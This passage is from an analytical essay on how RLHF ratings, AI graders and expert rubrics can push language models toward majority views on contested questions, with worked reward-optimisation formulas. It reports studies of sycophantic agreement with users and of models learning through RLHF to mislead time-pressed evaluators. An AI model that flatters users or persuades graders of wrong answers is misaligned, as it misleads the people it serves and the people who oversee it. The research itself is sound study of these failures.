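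As with ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings, the user and the rater were the same person, so a reply that matched the user's beliefs also matched the rater's. Suppose a crowdworker asks whether her stressful job gave her an ulcer and picks the reply that agrees. She may enjoy having her theory confirmed. Or she may not care about flattery and pick that reply because she believes stress causes ulcers, in which case she would have picked the same reply if a stranger had asked a neutral question. Nothing in the dataset shows which motive she had.

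The feature that GPT-4 labelled also covers only beliefs that showed in the conversation. If the same crowdworker had only asked what causes ulcers, the label would probably not have reflected her belief that stress does, though that belief could have influenced her choice just as much. The regression may therefore miss the kind of agreement with graders' beliefs that matters in a contested field.

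Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, distinguished two reasons why raters might prefer replies that agree with the user. A rater may choose the reply that feels more supportive or saves the user's face, even if she doesn't share the user's belief. Or she may prefer the reply that matches her own belief, which favours the user whenever she and the user agree. Shapira and colleagues called the second motive self-agreement. If it matters a good deal, the bias towards the user should be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers than when somebody else does. They conjectured that training on ratings by the prompt's own writer produces more sycophantic models.

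They did not test whether human raters reward what they already believe, and they did not compare ratings from authors with ratings from outsiders. Their two evaluations measured how existing reward models score replies that agree and replies that correct, and how selecting for high scores changes behaviour. Their theorems explain how a preference for agreement in the ratings can grow during training, whatever its source.

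Even if the conjecture is right, employing outside raters would not solve the problem in a contested field. Suppose every rater in 1985 believes ulcers come from acid. With outside raters, a patient who suspects bacteria no longer judges the answers to her own question, so her opinion no longer affects the ratings, but the raters' shared belief in acid affects them as much as before.

To test whether raters reward support for the user or agreement with their own beliefs, an experiment could record those beliefs first and then show raters other people's questions. A rater who blames acid would see some questions from users who suspect bacteria and others from users who have expressed no view. If she chooses the reply about bacteria for users who suspect bacteria, she is rewarding support for the user. If she chooses the reply about acid for both groups, she is following her own belief or something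 associated with it, such as better writing. Researchers could rule out that last possibility by making the replies equally well written and having raters with opposite beliefs judge the same pairs, much as Lord and colleagues did with capital punishment.

### Convincing falsehoods and outside raters

Sharma and colleagues ran a partial version of such an experiment. They assembled 266 common misconceptions, about half from the TruthfulQA benchmark and a podcast that debunks health fads. GPT-4 suggested the rest, and one of the researchers checked them. An imaginary user stated each misconception and asked for a comment. A model wrote one reply that corrected the user with an explanation and another that argued persuasively for the falsehood. To make the false reply as strong as possible, the researchers generated 4,096 drafts and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

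Five crowdworkers judged each pair, giving 1,330 comparisons in all. They were not the users who held the misconceptions. The researchers gave them minimal instructions, asking which reply was better and telling them not to look anything up. The crowdworkers tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

The reward model for Claude 2 showed a similar pattern. In most cases it scored a correction with an explanation higher than a persuasive falsehood, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the falsehood higher 45 per cent of the time. When the only alternative was a bare remark such as "that doesn't seem right to me", it scored the falsehood higher 95 per cent of the time, which has less to do with belief than with how much the reply offered.

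The raters were not the users, so flattery cannot easily explain their mistakes. They may have shared the misconception and so found the false reply more plausible, or they may have had no view and been convinced by a paragraph written to deceive them. The researchers did not ask the raters what they believed before showing them the replies, so the results fit both explanations equally well.

The difficulty scale also does not settle whether raters reward what they already believe. The scale is based on Claude 2's estimate of the probability that each misconception was true, which the researchers treated as a rough proxy for how likely a person would be to believe it. If the proxy is good, raters' worse performance on harder items points towards belief. But Claude 2 gave 76 per cent of the misconceptions a probability below 1 per cent, so most of the scale separates claims it was already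 almost certain were false. An item could also rank as hard because few people know anything about it. "The product of two irrational numbers is always irrational" is among the hardest, and it seems unlikely that many crowdworkers already had a firm opinion on it.

Nearly all the items were settled questions, which limits what the experiment can show about contested fields. For example, any rater allowed to search could have found out that the Sun does not look yellow from space. A few items were closer to live disputes, such as the claims that proven benefits justify rapidly scaling up mass deworming everywhere and that breastfeeding makes children much smarter. The answer key for these items was one researcher's reading of the evidence, and a rater who disagreed with it counted as fooled. The researchers acknowledged that some of the claims they had labeled misconceptions might turn out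 to be true, and they called the dataset a proof of concept.

Bai and colleagues reported some evidence on the other side. Training on their crowdworkers' ratings improved the accuracy of their larger models on TruthfulQA, which consists of questions that tempt people to repeat common myths. If raters mostly rewarded popular beliefs, accuracy should have fallen. The most likely reason it rose is that most raters knew most of these myths were false, or that their preference for careful answers on other questions taught the models habits that carried over. The benchmark only covers myths that experts reject, so it cannot show how the same ratings would affect a belief that experts and raters share.

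The same researchers expected human feedback to work best where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to write down as rules, and thought other techniques might train honesty better. People can tell at once whether a joke is funny, but their intuitions about what causes an unexplained disease are much less informative, though just as easy to elicit.

### Raters with no belief to reward

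On many hard questions the rater may hold no belief. In that case premise two fails as stated, and the ratings reflect something else. One candidate is authoritative writing, which the researchers defined as writing that is confident or forceful and may not adequately express nuance. In the regression on the 15,000 comparisons, this feature ranked close to agreement with the user, and sometimes above it.

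Raters who prefer confident replies could affect a model in much the same way as raters who share a belief. In 1985 a reply that blamed ulcers on acid could be short and firm, because textbooks were firm about it, while an accurate reply about bacteria had to hedge. A rater with no opinion about ulcers who preferred the firmer reply would still have pushed the model towards acid. The same preference would favour a fringe view just as much if it were stated as firmly. The view that gains would be the one the base model tends to state more firmly, which is probably the majority view in most fields.

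Familiarity may also influence ratings, and it is harder to separate from belief. Someone with no medical training may have heard all her life that worry gives people ulcers without ever thinking about whether it is true, so a reply that mentions stress sounds right to her. The training data would be much the same whether she believes the claim or only recognizes it. None of the 23 features measured how familiar an answer would seem to the rater, so we cannot estimate the effect of familiarity from the regression.

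Time pressure makes persuasion easier. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that evaluators who were short of time approved more wrong answers after the models had learned to persuade them than before. The researchers could tell that approval no longer tracked accuracy as well because they knew the correct answers. A rater with three minutes and an unsettled question is in a worse position, because no amount of extra time would let her check the answer.

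The most radical version of this explanation is that some ratings express no preference at all. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) drew on decades of survey research showing that people answer questions they have no opinion about, to be polite or to avoid looking ignorant. They called these answers non-attitudes and distinguished them from preferences that people construct on the spot, which depend on whatever the question brings to mind, and from stable preferences, which stay the same when the question is reworded or repeated.

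They then looked for instability in two public datasets in which people scored prompts or replies on a 100-point scale. They paired similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more.

| Dataset | Similar pairs rated by one person | Inconsistent pairs | Typical rater's share of inconsistent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (19.9%) | 56.4% |
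| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (35.7%) | 36.7% |

One person in PRISM rated the same exchange, a "Hello" answered with an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on separate occasions. A PluriHarms rater gave one request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems a harm score of 100 and another a score of 0, apparently because of the wording. The researchers examined 44 cases in PRISM in which someone gave clearly different scores to identical exchanges. They classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot.

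Those 44 cases were all inconsistent to begin with, so the proportions do not describe ratings in general. The headline rate for PluriHarms also overstates the problem. It comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that four of these pairs differed in meaning, so a careful rater should have scored the two prompts differently. On the three pairs that meant the same thing, 70.8 per cent of raters stayed within 15 points and 16.7 per cent differed by more than 30.

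The PluriHarms ratings also concerned harm, and many of the PRISM cases concerned greetings or matters of opinion. Raters in neither dataset had to choose between rival factual accounts, so the data show that ratings can be unstable, but not how unstable they are on a question such as the cause of ulcers. Crowdworkers' ratings might be more stable on such a question if they think they know the answer, or less stable if they know they don't.

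If instability did dominate on contested questions, it would weaken the argument about graders, provided the ratings varied at random. With enough such ratings, a reward model would learn roughly no preference between two accounts, and the base model's mixture of answers would survive that part of training largely intact. But the variation in PluriHarms was not random. The less consistent raters also judged prompts to be less harmful, by about 13 points on average, and removing them reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could also shift many raters in the same direction, but so far they have only proposed an audit, without results.

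Ghafouri and colleagues recommend giving less weight to the answers of unstable raters. This may well improve the data on questions of taste or harm, but on a contested scientific question it would favor raters who give the same answer every time. In 1985, those would have included gastroenterologists who were sure that acid caused ulcers.

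## Whether AI graders and expert rubrics do better

AI graders could avoid some of the weaknesses of human raters. They don't get tired, their pretraining text covers far more medicine than a crowdworker has read, and a developer can give them an answer key or an expert's list of criteria. If crowdworkers reward popular misconceptions, a well-informed model should do better. It is less clear that it would do better where the experts are wrong, because a model learns about a field mostly from what its experts have written.

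### How a verdict becomes a reward

An AI grader can compare two answers or score one at a time. *GreekBarBench* (2025), a benchmark of free-text legal questions, uses scoring because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of models. Developers can use an AI grader's pairwise choices in place of human comparisons to train a reward model or run DPO. They can also use its scores directly as the reward in reinforcement learning.

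The verdict depends on what the grader receives along with the answer. If it receives only the question, it has to rely on what it learned in training. If it also receives a reference answer, it only has to decide whether the two answers mean the same thing. A rubric, a list of criteria with points attached, splits the judgement into smaller ones.

A gastroenterologist in 1985 might have written a rubric that gave four points for warning about signs of bleeding, three for explaining the role of acid and three for naming a drug that reduces it, and took away two for recommending an unproven treatment. The reward is the points earned divided by the ten available. A reply that does the first three things earns 1.0, but if it also suggests trying antibiotics, it earns 0.8. The grader needs no opinion about bacteria to lower the score, because the gastroenterologist's opinion is already in the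 rubric.

An AI grader without a reference or a rubric is limited by its own knowledge. Krumdick and colleagues (2025) argued in *No Free Labels* that AI graders can reliably mark only questions they could have answered themselves. Their published data include model answers to questions on subjects such as accounting, with labels for correctness that an accountant can supply. On a contested question, no one, including the grader, can be sure of the answer, so the grader's verdict can reflect little more than which account its training made most plausible.

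Giving graders more to read helps with some questions. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) asked three graders to find errors in other models' output, with and without the source material the output was meant to respect. The most expensive grader cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. On one dataset of labelled claims, the graders scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source, where 0.5 is chance, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Even the worst grader with the source did far better than the best one without it. A grader given the Perth study could likewise have checked whether a reply about ulcers described the study faithfully, but not whether the bacterium caused the ulcers.

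The same researchers, who work at the company Hosho, found that a reference answer improved grading on questions with a single right answer but made it worse on news summaries, where many different summaries of an article can be acceptable. Putting a correct reference summary next to the article removed 82 per cent of the precision that the article had added. They did not test contested science, but a question with several defensible answers seems more like a summary than a quiz question, so grading against a single reference may penalise good answers there too.

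Developers often justify an AI grader by how well it agrees with people. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI dental hygiene coach, cites earlier work in which strong graders matched human preferences on general chat more than 80 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that they can replace crowdworkers at lower cost, but a grader could agree just as often by sharing the crowdworkers' mistakes. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes that graders fine-tuned on human ratings inherit the biases in those ratings. Consistency is no better as a test, since in another experiment described in the dental study, two small graders gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel.

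### When the answer key contradicts the grader

A language model's belief here means the answer it gives when asked a question directly. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when that belief conflicts with the reference answer. They took four public question sets, including 1,000 science questions from SciQ, and replaced the reference answers with different ones.

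A random swap replaced the reference answer with another answer of the same type from the same dataset. For example, Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* became Bing Russell instead of Shere Khan. A plausible swap used a believable wrong answer supplied by GPT-5, such as that Iceland consists of a series of glaciers rather than volcanoes. The researchers kept only swaps that conflicted with the graders' own beliefs. For each question, they also prepared two full-sentence replies, one matching the original reference and one matching the new one.

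Graders were told to mark each reply against the reference provided, so with the new reference they should accept the reply about Bing Russell and reject the one about Shere Khan, even if that seems odd. The test covered thirteen graders from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families. The table gives percentages for seven of them on SciQ with random swaps. The last two columns show how often each grader accepted each reply after the reference had changed.

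| Grader | Accuracy, original key | Accuracy, swapped key | Accepted the reply that matched the swapped key | Accepted the reply that contradicted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 14.0 | 14.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 30.3 | 57.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7 | 35.1 | 47.1 | 76.9 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 14.7 | 16.1 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0 | 85.2 | 94.4 | 25.4 |
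| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 98.3 | 58.3 | 92.7 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 98.8 | 8.2 |

The last two columns show that GPT-4o rejected about 86 per cent of the replies whichever key they matched. It got 49.8 per cent of the verdicts right only because the swapped key required it to reject half the replies. Qwen-2.5-72B accepted 77 per cent of the replies that matched the old key and contradicted the new one, but fewer than half of those that matched the new key.

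These two failures would have different effects in training. GPT-4o would have given almost no reward to either reply, so the model being trained would have learned little. Qwen-2.5-72B would have rewarded agreement with its own belief over agreement with the written key, which is the AI counterpart of the argument's second premise.

To check that belief was responsible, the researchers first asked each grader the questions, selected those where its answer differed from the original key, and made its answer the new key. In the results they show, which are for a set of general-knowledge questions called NQ-Open, the gap in accuracy between the original and new keys almost disappeared. The graders could evidently follow a changed key when it matched their own answers, so they had not simply misunderstood the task.

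This control does not rule out every other explanation. A random swap is often absurd, and a grader may treat an absurd key as a data error, whereas its own answer will never look absurd to it. Plausible swaps are a fairer guide to disputed science, and they caused smaller drops. With plausible swaps, GPT-4o's score on SciQ fell from 99.1 to 77.1 per cent, less than half the fall with random swaps. Some of the headline effect therefore comes from how strange the new keys were, but a 22-point fall on believable answers is still large.

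Graders' accuracy fell more when the new reference was a famous person than when it was an obscure one, and more on facts that never change than on facts that change quickly. Lee and colleagues interpret both patterns as a sign that graders resist the reference most where their own beliefs are strongest.

If they are right, a grader will tend to follow the answer key on questions where its training text was divided and resist it where the text was nearly unanimous, even if the text was wrong. For example, suppose a developer in 1995 corrected an answer key on the cause of ulcers from acid to bacteria but kept a grader whose training text ended in 1985. The grader could well have rejected replies that matched the new key.

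A grader's resistance to the answer key is sometimes useful. The experiment counted it as an error because the instruction was to follow the reference, but real answer keys contain mistakes, and a grader that overrides them can prevent a model from learning them. One question in the set asks for a word that means separation of church and state. The key gives "separationism", while GPT-4o answered "secularism", and few people would want to train a model out of that answer.

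### Newer graders and the swapped key

GPT-5 shows little of this fault. Its accuracy never fell by more than 2.8 points across the four question sets and both kinds of swap. The paper's statement that all the graders showed substantial drops does not match its figures for GPT-5.

Reasoning seems to have helped more than size did. The version of Qwen-3-30B that reasons before answering fell by 13.8 points on SciQ with random swaps, while the version that answers at once fell by 49.3. Qwen-2.5-72B fell further than the much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B. But the reasoning version of Qwen-3-4B accepted most of both replies and lost 40 points.

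Prompting an older model to reason does not reliably make it follow the reference. The researchers tried several changes of prompt on GPT-4o. Telling it to rely only on the reference reduced its fall on SciQ with random swaps from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to think step by step increased the fall to 66.2 points, although it helped a little with plausible swaps. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict into an incorrect one, and in every case the model had used its own knowledge of the world instead of the reference.

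GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and OpenAI has released stronger models since. The most capable graders today probably follow a key well. But training needs so many verdicts that developers have a reason to use smaller, cheaper graders, and the smaller models in this experiment did much worse.

A grader that follows the answer key faithfully also reproduces its errors. GPT-5 accepted 98.8 per cent of the SciQ replies that matched a false reference. Following the key is what a developer wants when experts have the answer right, but when they have it wrong, the reward will pass on their mistake more reliably than it would with a grader that sometimes departs from the key. Every question in the experiment had a key, so the results cannot show whether GPT-5 rewards replies that match its own beliefs when no key is supplied.

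### One-sided verdicts on mixed evidence

On many contested questions, the best answer is that the evidence points both ways. A grader can reward that answer only if it will reach the same conclusion itself. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested whether graders do so, using claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset. Each claim comes with evidence that annotators collected and is labeled as supported, refuted, lacking enough evidence or having conflicting evidence. Xu gave the graders 150 claims labeled as conflicting, along with all of the evidence for each, so they could not miss one side by failing to search for it.

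The prompt made it unusually easy to answer correctly. It described four situations that call for the "conflicting" verdict, and included an instruction not to turn a mixed case into a refutation and three worked examples, all with the verdict "conflicting". Four recent models still chose one side in 21 to 48 per cent of cases. When Xu cut the prompt to the four labels with a few words on each, the rate rose to around 60 per cent for every model.

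| Grader | One-sided verdicts, detailed prompt (%) | One-sided verdicts, neutral prompt (%) | One-sided verdicts given after the grader had listed counterevidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3 | 63.3 | 18 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0 | 64.4 | 23 of 33 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0 | 63.1 | 27 of 58 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3 | 59.3 | 13 of 37 |

The last column comes from a variant in which each grader listed the evidence for and against the claim, then gave its verdict with the list in view. GPT-5.6 Terra still chose a side 27 times, and in 18 of those cases its own list included evidence for the other side. The typical list contained two such items.

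Making the lists reduced one-sided verdicts for three of the four graders, but not always because they judged better. GPT-5.6 Terra avoided 17 one-sided verdicts but added 11 false reports of conflict, as the share of clear-cut claims it called conflicting rose from 9 to 20 per cent.

Xu also tried a panel of three older models that decided by majority vote. The panel gave one-sided verdicts on 28 of the 150 claims, and Xu had complete votes for 27 of them. All three models chose the same side in 14 cases, and in the other 13 two models outvoted one that had declined to choose. Adding graders and taking the majority can therefore discard a grader's decision not to choose a side, which is the verdict a contested question calls for.

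The label "conflicting" is open to dispute. One example is the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refutes it for healthy people, with a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. The panel called the claim refuted, and many careful readers would agree. When two people independently reviewed 20 claims for Xu, they chose the same label for only 10. One judged three claims truly conflicting and the other two, with none in common. Xu did not complete the larger review and reports no human-confirmed rate, so some of the graders' one-sided verdicts may have been reasonable.

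A grader can list counterevidence without giving it much weight, just as a physician can mention a weak study and be right to dismiss it. Xu did not record what the models believed about the claims beforehand, so we can't tell whether they sided with their own beliefs. The models also chose a side on some claims that had too little evidence, which suggests a more general tendency to settle questions that should stay open.

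This tendency could affect training even if the grader has no opinion on the subject, much as a preference for confident replies could in human raters. In 1985, a grader with this tendency would have preferred a reply that gave a definite cause for ulcers, and the literature at the time made it easier to conclude that the cause was acid.

### Majorities, experts and dates

AI graders may also respond to who supports an answer. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested six models for twelve kinds of bias by changing something that should not affect the verdict and checking whether the verdict changed. To test for bandwagon bias, the favouring of majority opinion, they added a statement that 90 per cent of people believed one of the replies was better. To test for authority bias, they attached an invented book citation to a reply. They concluded that the advanced models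 did well overall but still showed significant biases in certain tasks.

The bandwagon test measures whether a grader can ignore a majority opinion stated in the prompt. But a model learns the majority view of a medical field from thousands of documents that assert it as fact. A grader could ignore every statement that 90 per cent of people think something and still reward the majority view, because it has learned to treat that view as true.

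In *The Silent Judge*, Mariorivad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave GPT-4o 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and labelled each answer with a source. GPT-4o chose the first answer 62 per cent of the time when it was credited to an expert and the second to an unknown source, but 44 per cent of the time when the labels were swapped and the answers left unchanged. The gap was smaller when the label was "human" instead of "expert", at 54 against 47 per cent, and could easily be noise with only 100 pairs.

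Preferring an expert's answer is reasonable for a reader who cannot check either one, but in a contested field it would strengthen whatever view most experts held. A preference for recent answers could push the other way. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72 per cent of the time when the labels dated it to 2025 and its rival to 1950, and 42 per cent of the time with the dates reversed. For Gemini-2.5-Flash the figures were 58 and 42 per cent. In 1985 a grader with both preferences might have been drawn to the textbook account by its authority and to the Perth study by its novelty.

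The graders had to justify each choice, and they cited qualities such as clarity and completeness but never the labels. Mahoney's reviewers had likewise found a real fault in the paper whose conclusion they disliked, so their stated reasons did not reveal the bias either. An AI grader's explanations are therefore a poor guide to whether it favours the experts. Mariorivad and colleagues found the effect only because they could switch the labels and leave everything else unchanged.

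### Criteria and keys written by experts

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses an AI grader to score replies to health questions against criteria that physicians wrote. This should prevent many of the errors that lay raters make. A crowdworker may not notice that a fluent reply leaves out the most important warning, but a physician can make that warning a criterion and give it the most points. A specialist's answer key or rubric would probably have prevented most of the mistakes that crowdworkers made on the misconceptions in Sharma and colleagues' experiment.

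Written criteria also make the experts' beliefs visible. If a gastroenterologist writes that a reply should lose two points for suggesting antibiotics, a colleague can object to that line and propose another. A developer can then edit the rubric, whereas correcting thousands of past comparisons would mean collecting them again.

Using several AI graders may not remove the remaining errors, because different graders can make the same ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared a decision model, a cheaper type of grader, with three language models. The decision model made 92 errors on HealthBench. In those cases, 55.8 per cent of the language models' verdicts repeated the error, about twice the 27.5 per cent expected if their errors had been independent. Across several other datasets, the decision model made 84 errors with high confidence, and the median score of the three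 language models gave the same wrong answer on 82 of them.

The models may make the same errors because they were trained on similar text, in which case a second opinion from another model adds little. Or some of the labels may be wrong, so that some of the shared errors are actually correct judgements. On contested questions, a developer who sees several graders agree against an expert cannot tell from the agreement which side is mistaken. However, *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites an earlier finding that a panel of small graders from different families followed human ratings better than one large grader did.

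Experts also disagree with one another about how to mark. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reproduces one answer from the Thai bar exam that three human examiners marked 1, 7 and 8. The examiner who gave it 1 wrote that it left out the decisive legal provision. Three AI graders gave the same answer 5.5, 6 and 5.5. At least two of them also noticed the missing provision, but decided that the conclusion was correct and the reasoning acceptable. This single example doesn't show how often examiners differ so widely.

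The AI graders' scores were close to the examiners' average of 5.3, although no examiner had given a mark near it. A reward based on the AI scores would not have reflected the experts' disagreement about whether the missing provision was fatal. A rubric has a similar effect, because its author has to decide before grading how many points to deduct for the omission.

Answer keys hide disagreement in the same way. Agreement among AVeriTeC's annotators on their verdicts was 0.619, where 0 is again chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers usually regard that as substantial, but another annotator would still have labelled a good many claims differently. As Xu points out, the dataset's creators did not publish separate figures for the claims labelled as conflicting, where disagreement seems most likely. The final key still gives one label for each claim, and a grader that follows it will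 treat every label as equally certain.

### Written rules for disputed questions

Experts can't write a rubric for every question a model might face, so developers also write general rules. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its models, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec. An AI grader can apply these rules to any pair of answers, including answers on subjects the rule writers never considered. On disputed science, the grader's judgments then depend heavily on how the rules are worded.

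A grader could be told to prefer the answer that follows the position of recognised medical authorities. In 1985, a grader applying this rule correctly, with no bias of its own, would have favoured the reply that mentioned only acid. A grader told instead to prefer the answer that best describes the evidence for each view would have favoured the reply that mentioned the Perth study and called it preliminary, provided the grader could tell a preliminary result from a worthless one.

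The rule about authorities has strong arguments in its favour. Most challenges to medical consensus fail, and a grader that weighs the evidence itself may be fooled by a bad study or an invented citation. Patients could be harmed if a model learned to present every dissenting theory as plausible. A developer who cannot check the answers may reasonably trust a field's experts over a grader's reading of their papers, and will usually be right to do so.

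The drawback is that the rule defines a right answer as one that experts agree on. Under the 1985 rubric, a reply earns three points for explaining the role of acid whether or not acid is the cause. As with human ratings, a model that repeats the experts scores as well as an accurate model where the experts are right, and better where they are wrong. Neither further training on the same rubric nor a more capable grader can correct this, because the grader is already applying the rubric as written.

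The rule about evidence avoids this problem only if graders can follow it. Xu found that detailed instructions cut one-sided verdicts by more than half for GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, but both models still took a side on about three in ten of the claims labelled as conflicting.

A rubric's author can make grading easier by asking for facts about the evidence instead of a conclusion. A criterion for the ulcer question could have given points for reporting that the Perth study found the bacterium in all 13 of its patients with duodenal ulcers, and that nobody had yet shown that killing it kept ulcers from coming back. A gastroenterologist certain of the acid theory could have marked that criterion as accurately as Marshall could.

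## How a slight lean in the ratings becomes a near-certain answer

Graders may favour the majority view because they believe it or because a rubric awards points for it. Either way, their verdicts will lean towards it. The argument's third premise is that the reward model learns this lean, and the fourth is that optimisation magnifies it. Two formulas describe these steps.

### From choices to scores

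Most reward models use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by comparing them in pairs. For two answers A and B to the same question:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) is the reward (score) of answer A, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function that Sharma and colleagues used in their regression. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent. Conversely, the gap equals ln(P/(1 − P)), the natural logarithm of the odds. If raters choose the consensus answer over a dissenting one 75 per cent of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 and the gap is ln 3, or about 1.1. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula predicts the raters' choices as well as possible.

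The formula assumes that each answer has a hidden value to raters and that every judgement adds random noise of a particular kind. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) calls the formula "correctly specified" when real choices obey it. That is a demanding condition, because the gaps in value have to add up. If raters choose the consensus answer over a hedged one 60 per cent of the time (a gap of 0.4) and the hedged answer over the dissenting one 67 per cent of the time (a gap of 0.7), they must choose consensus over dissent 75 per cent of the time (a gap of 1.1), which real raters may not do.

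### Reward against distance from the base model

Developers then train the language model to earn more reward without moving far from where it started. In the usual formulation, training looks for the probabilities π that maximise

average reward under π − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base)

For each answer y, π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives it, and π_base(y) is the probability before this stage of training, which usually follows supervised fine-tuning. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved these probabilities. It is the sum, over all answers, of π(y) × ln(π(y)/π_base(y)), and it is zero if nothing has changed. The larger the optimisation pressure, β, the smaller the penalty for a given divergence.

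In an invented example of the trade-off, the base model gives the consensus answer 60 per cent of the time and a dissenting answer 40 per cent. Raters prefer the consensus answer 75 per cent of the time, so it has a reward of 1.10 and the dissenting answer has a reward of 0. The table shows the reward the model would gain and the penalty it would incur at four shares of consensus answers.

| Share of consensus answers | Average reward | KL distance | Total at β = 1 | Total at β = 3 |
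|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (no change) | 0.659 | 0 | 0.659 | 0.659 |
| 81.8% | 0.899 | 0.110 | 0.788 | 0.862 |
| 97.6% | 1.072 | 0.407 | 0.665 | 0.936 |
| 100% | 1.099 | 0.511 | 0.588 | 0.928 |

At β = 1 the total is highest at about 82 per cent, because moving further adds little reward and much distance. At β = 3 distance counts a third as much, so the total is highest at 97.6 per cent.

There is no need to search for these optima, because the problem has an exact solution:

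π(y) = π_base(y) × exp(β × r(y)) / Z

The formula multiplies each answer's base probability by exp(β × r(y)), or e raised to the power β times the reward. It then divides by Z, the sum of these products over all answers, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. At β = 1, the consensus answer gets 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and the dissenting answer gets 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, so the consensus share is 1.8/2.2, or 82 per cent. At β = 3, the consensus multiplier is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, and the share is 16.2/16.6, or 97.6 per cent.

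Every extra unit of β triples the odds of the consensus answer, so its probability can exceed both the base model's 60 per cent and the raters' 75 per cent, even though no rater was more than mildly in favour. In ten tries, the base model would almost certainly give the dissenting answer at least once. After training at β = 3, the chance of that falls to about 22 per cent.

If the base model already gives the consensus answer 95 per cent of the time, the same raters and pressure raise that figure only to 99.8 per cent.

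### How small a lean is enough

A β of 3 may be mild. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report that the weight on the distance penalty is usually between 0.01 and 0.1, which corresponds to a β between 10 and 100. (They use β for the weight itself, the inverse of β here.) They calculated that with a β of 10 as defined here and an evenly balanced starting model, an answer that 80 per cent of raters prefer would appear 99.9999 per cent of the time. DPO has the same solution, so skipping the reward model does not avoid the effect.

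The next table applies the formula to a base model that gives the consensus answer 60 per cent of the time. It shows the percentage of answers that match the consensus after training.

| Raters who prefer the consensus answer | β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 10 | β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 61.0 | 62.8 | 69.1 | 98.8 |
| 56% | 65.6 | 75.6 | 94.4 | over 99.99 |
| 75% | 81.8 | 97.6 | over 99.99 | over 99.99 |

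The lean in the middle row is about the size of the largest effects in the regression by Sharma and colleagues. If graders' own beliefs had an equally small effect, it would matter little at β = 1 and a great deal at β = 10.

Answers to a contested question often include a hedged one that presents the majority view as established but not certain. The next example uses three answers whose rewards match the 60, 67 and 75 per cent preferences above.

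| Answer | Base model | Reward | β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 45% | 0 | 60% | 80% | 98.6% |
| Dissent | 20% | −1.1 | 9% | 1% | under 0.01% |
| Hedged | 35% | −0.4 | 31% | 19% | 1.4% |

At β = 3 the dissenting answer has nearly vanished, and the hedged answer, the best of the three in 1985, has lost almost half its share because raters liked it slightly less than the firm consensus answer. If raters had instead preferred the hedged answer by the same modest margin, β = 3 would have given it 72 per cent, and the firm consensus answer would have fallen to 28 per cent.

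### Where ratings have most leverage

In these examples all answers of one kind have the same reward. Real replies that blame acid for ulcers differ in length, tone and care, and their scores differ too. Shapira and colleagues therefore proved their results for groups of replies. Let g be 1 if a reply has some feature and 0 if it does not. Their first theorem gives the exact change in how often the feature appears:

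change in frequency = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

Cov is the covariance across the base model's own replies, which is positive if replies with the feature tend to have larger values of e^(βr). The feature becomes more common after training if this covariance is positive and less common if it is negative. Since a feature is either present or absent, the formula can also be written as

change in frequency = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

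where p is the feature's frequency in the base model, m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among replies that have it, and m₀ is the average among replies that do not. In the two-answer example at β = 3, this gives 0.6 × 0.4 × (27 − 1)/16.6 = 0.376, the rise from 60 to 97.6 per cent.

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the base model is evenly split. It is 0.24 at a base frequency of 60 per cent and 0.0475 at 95 per cent, so under weak pressure the same raters have about five times as much influence in the first case as in the second. The argument about contested fields therefore needs its first premise, that the base model is undecided.

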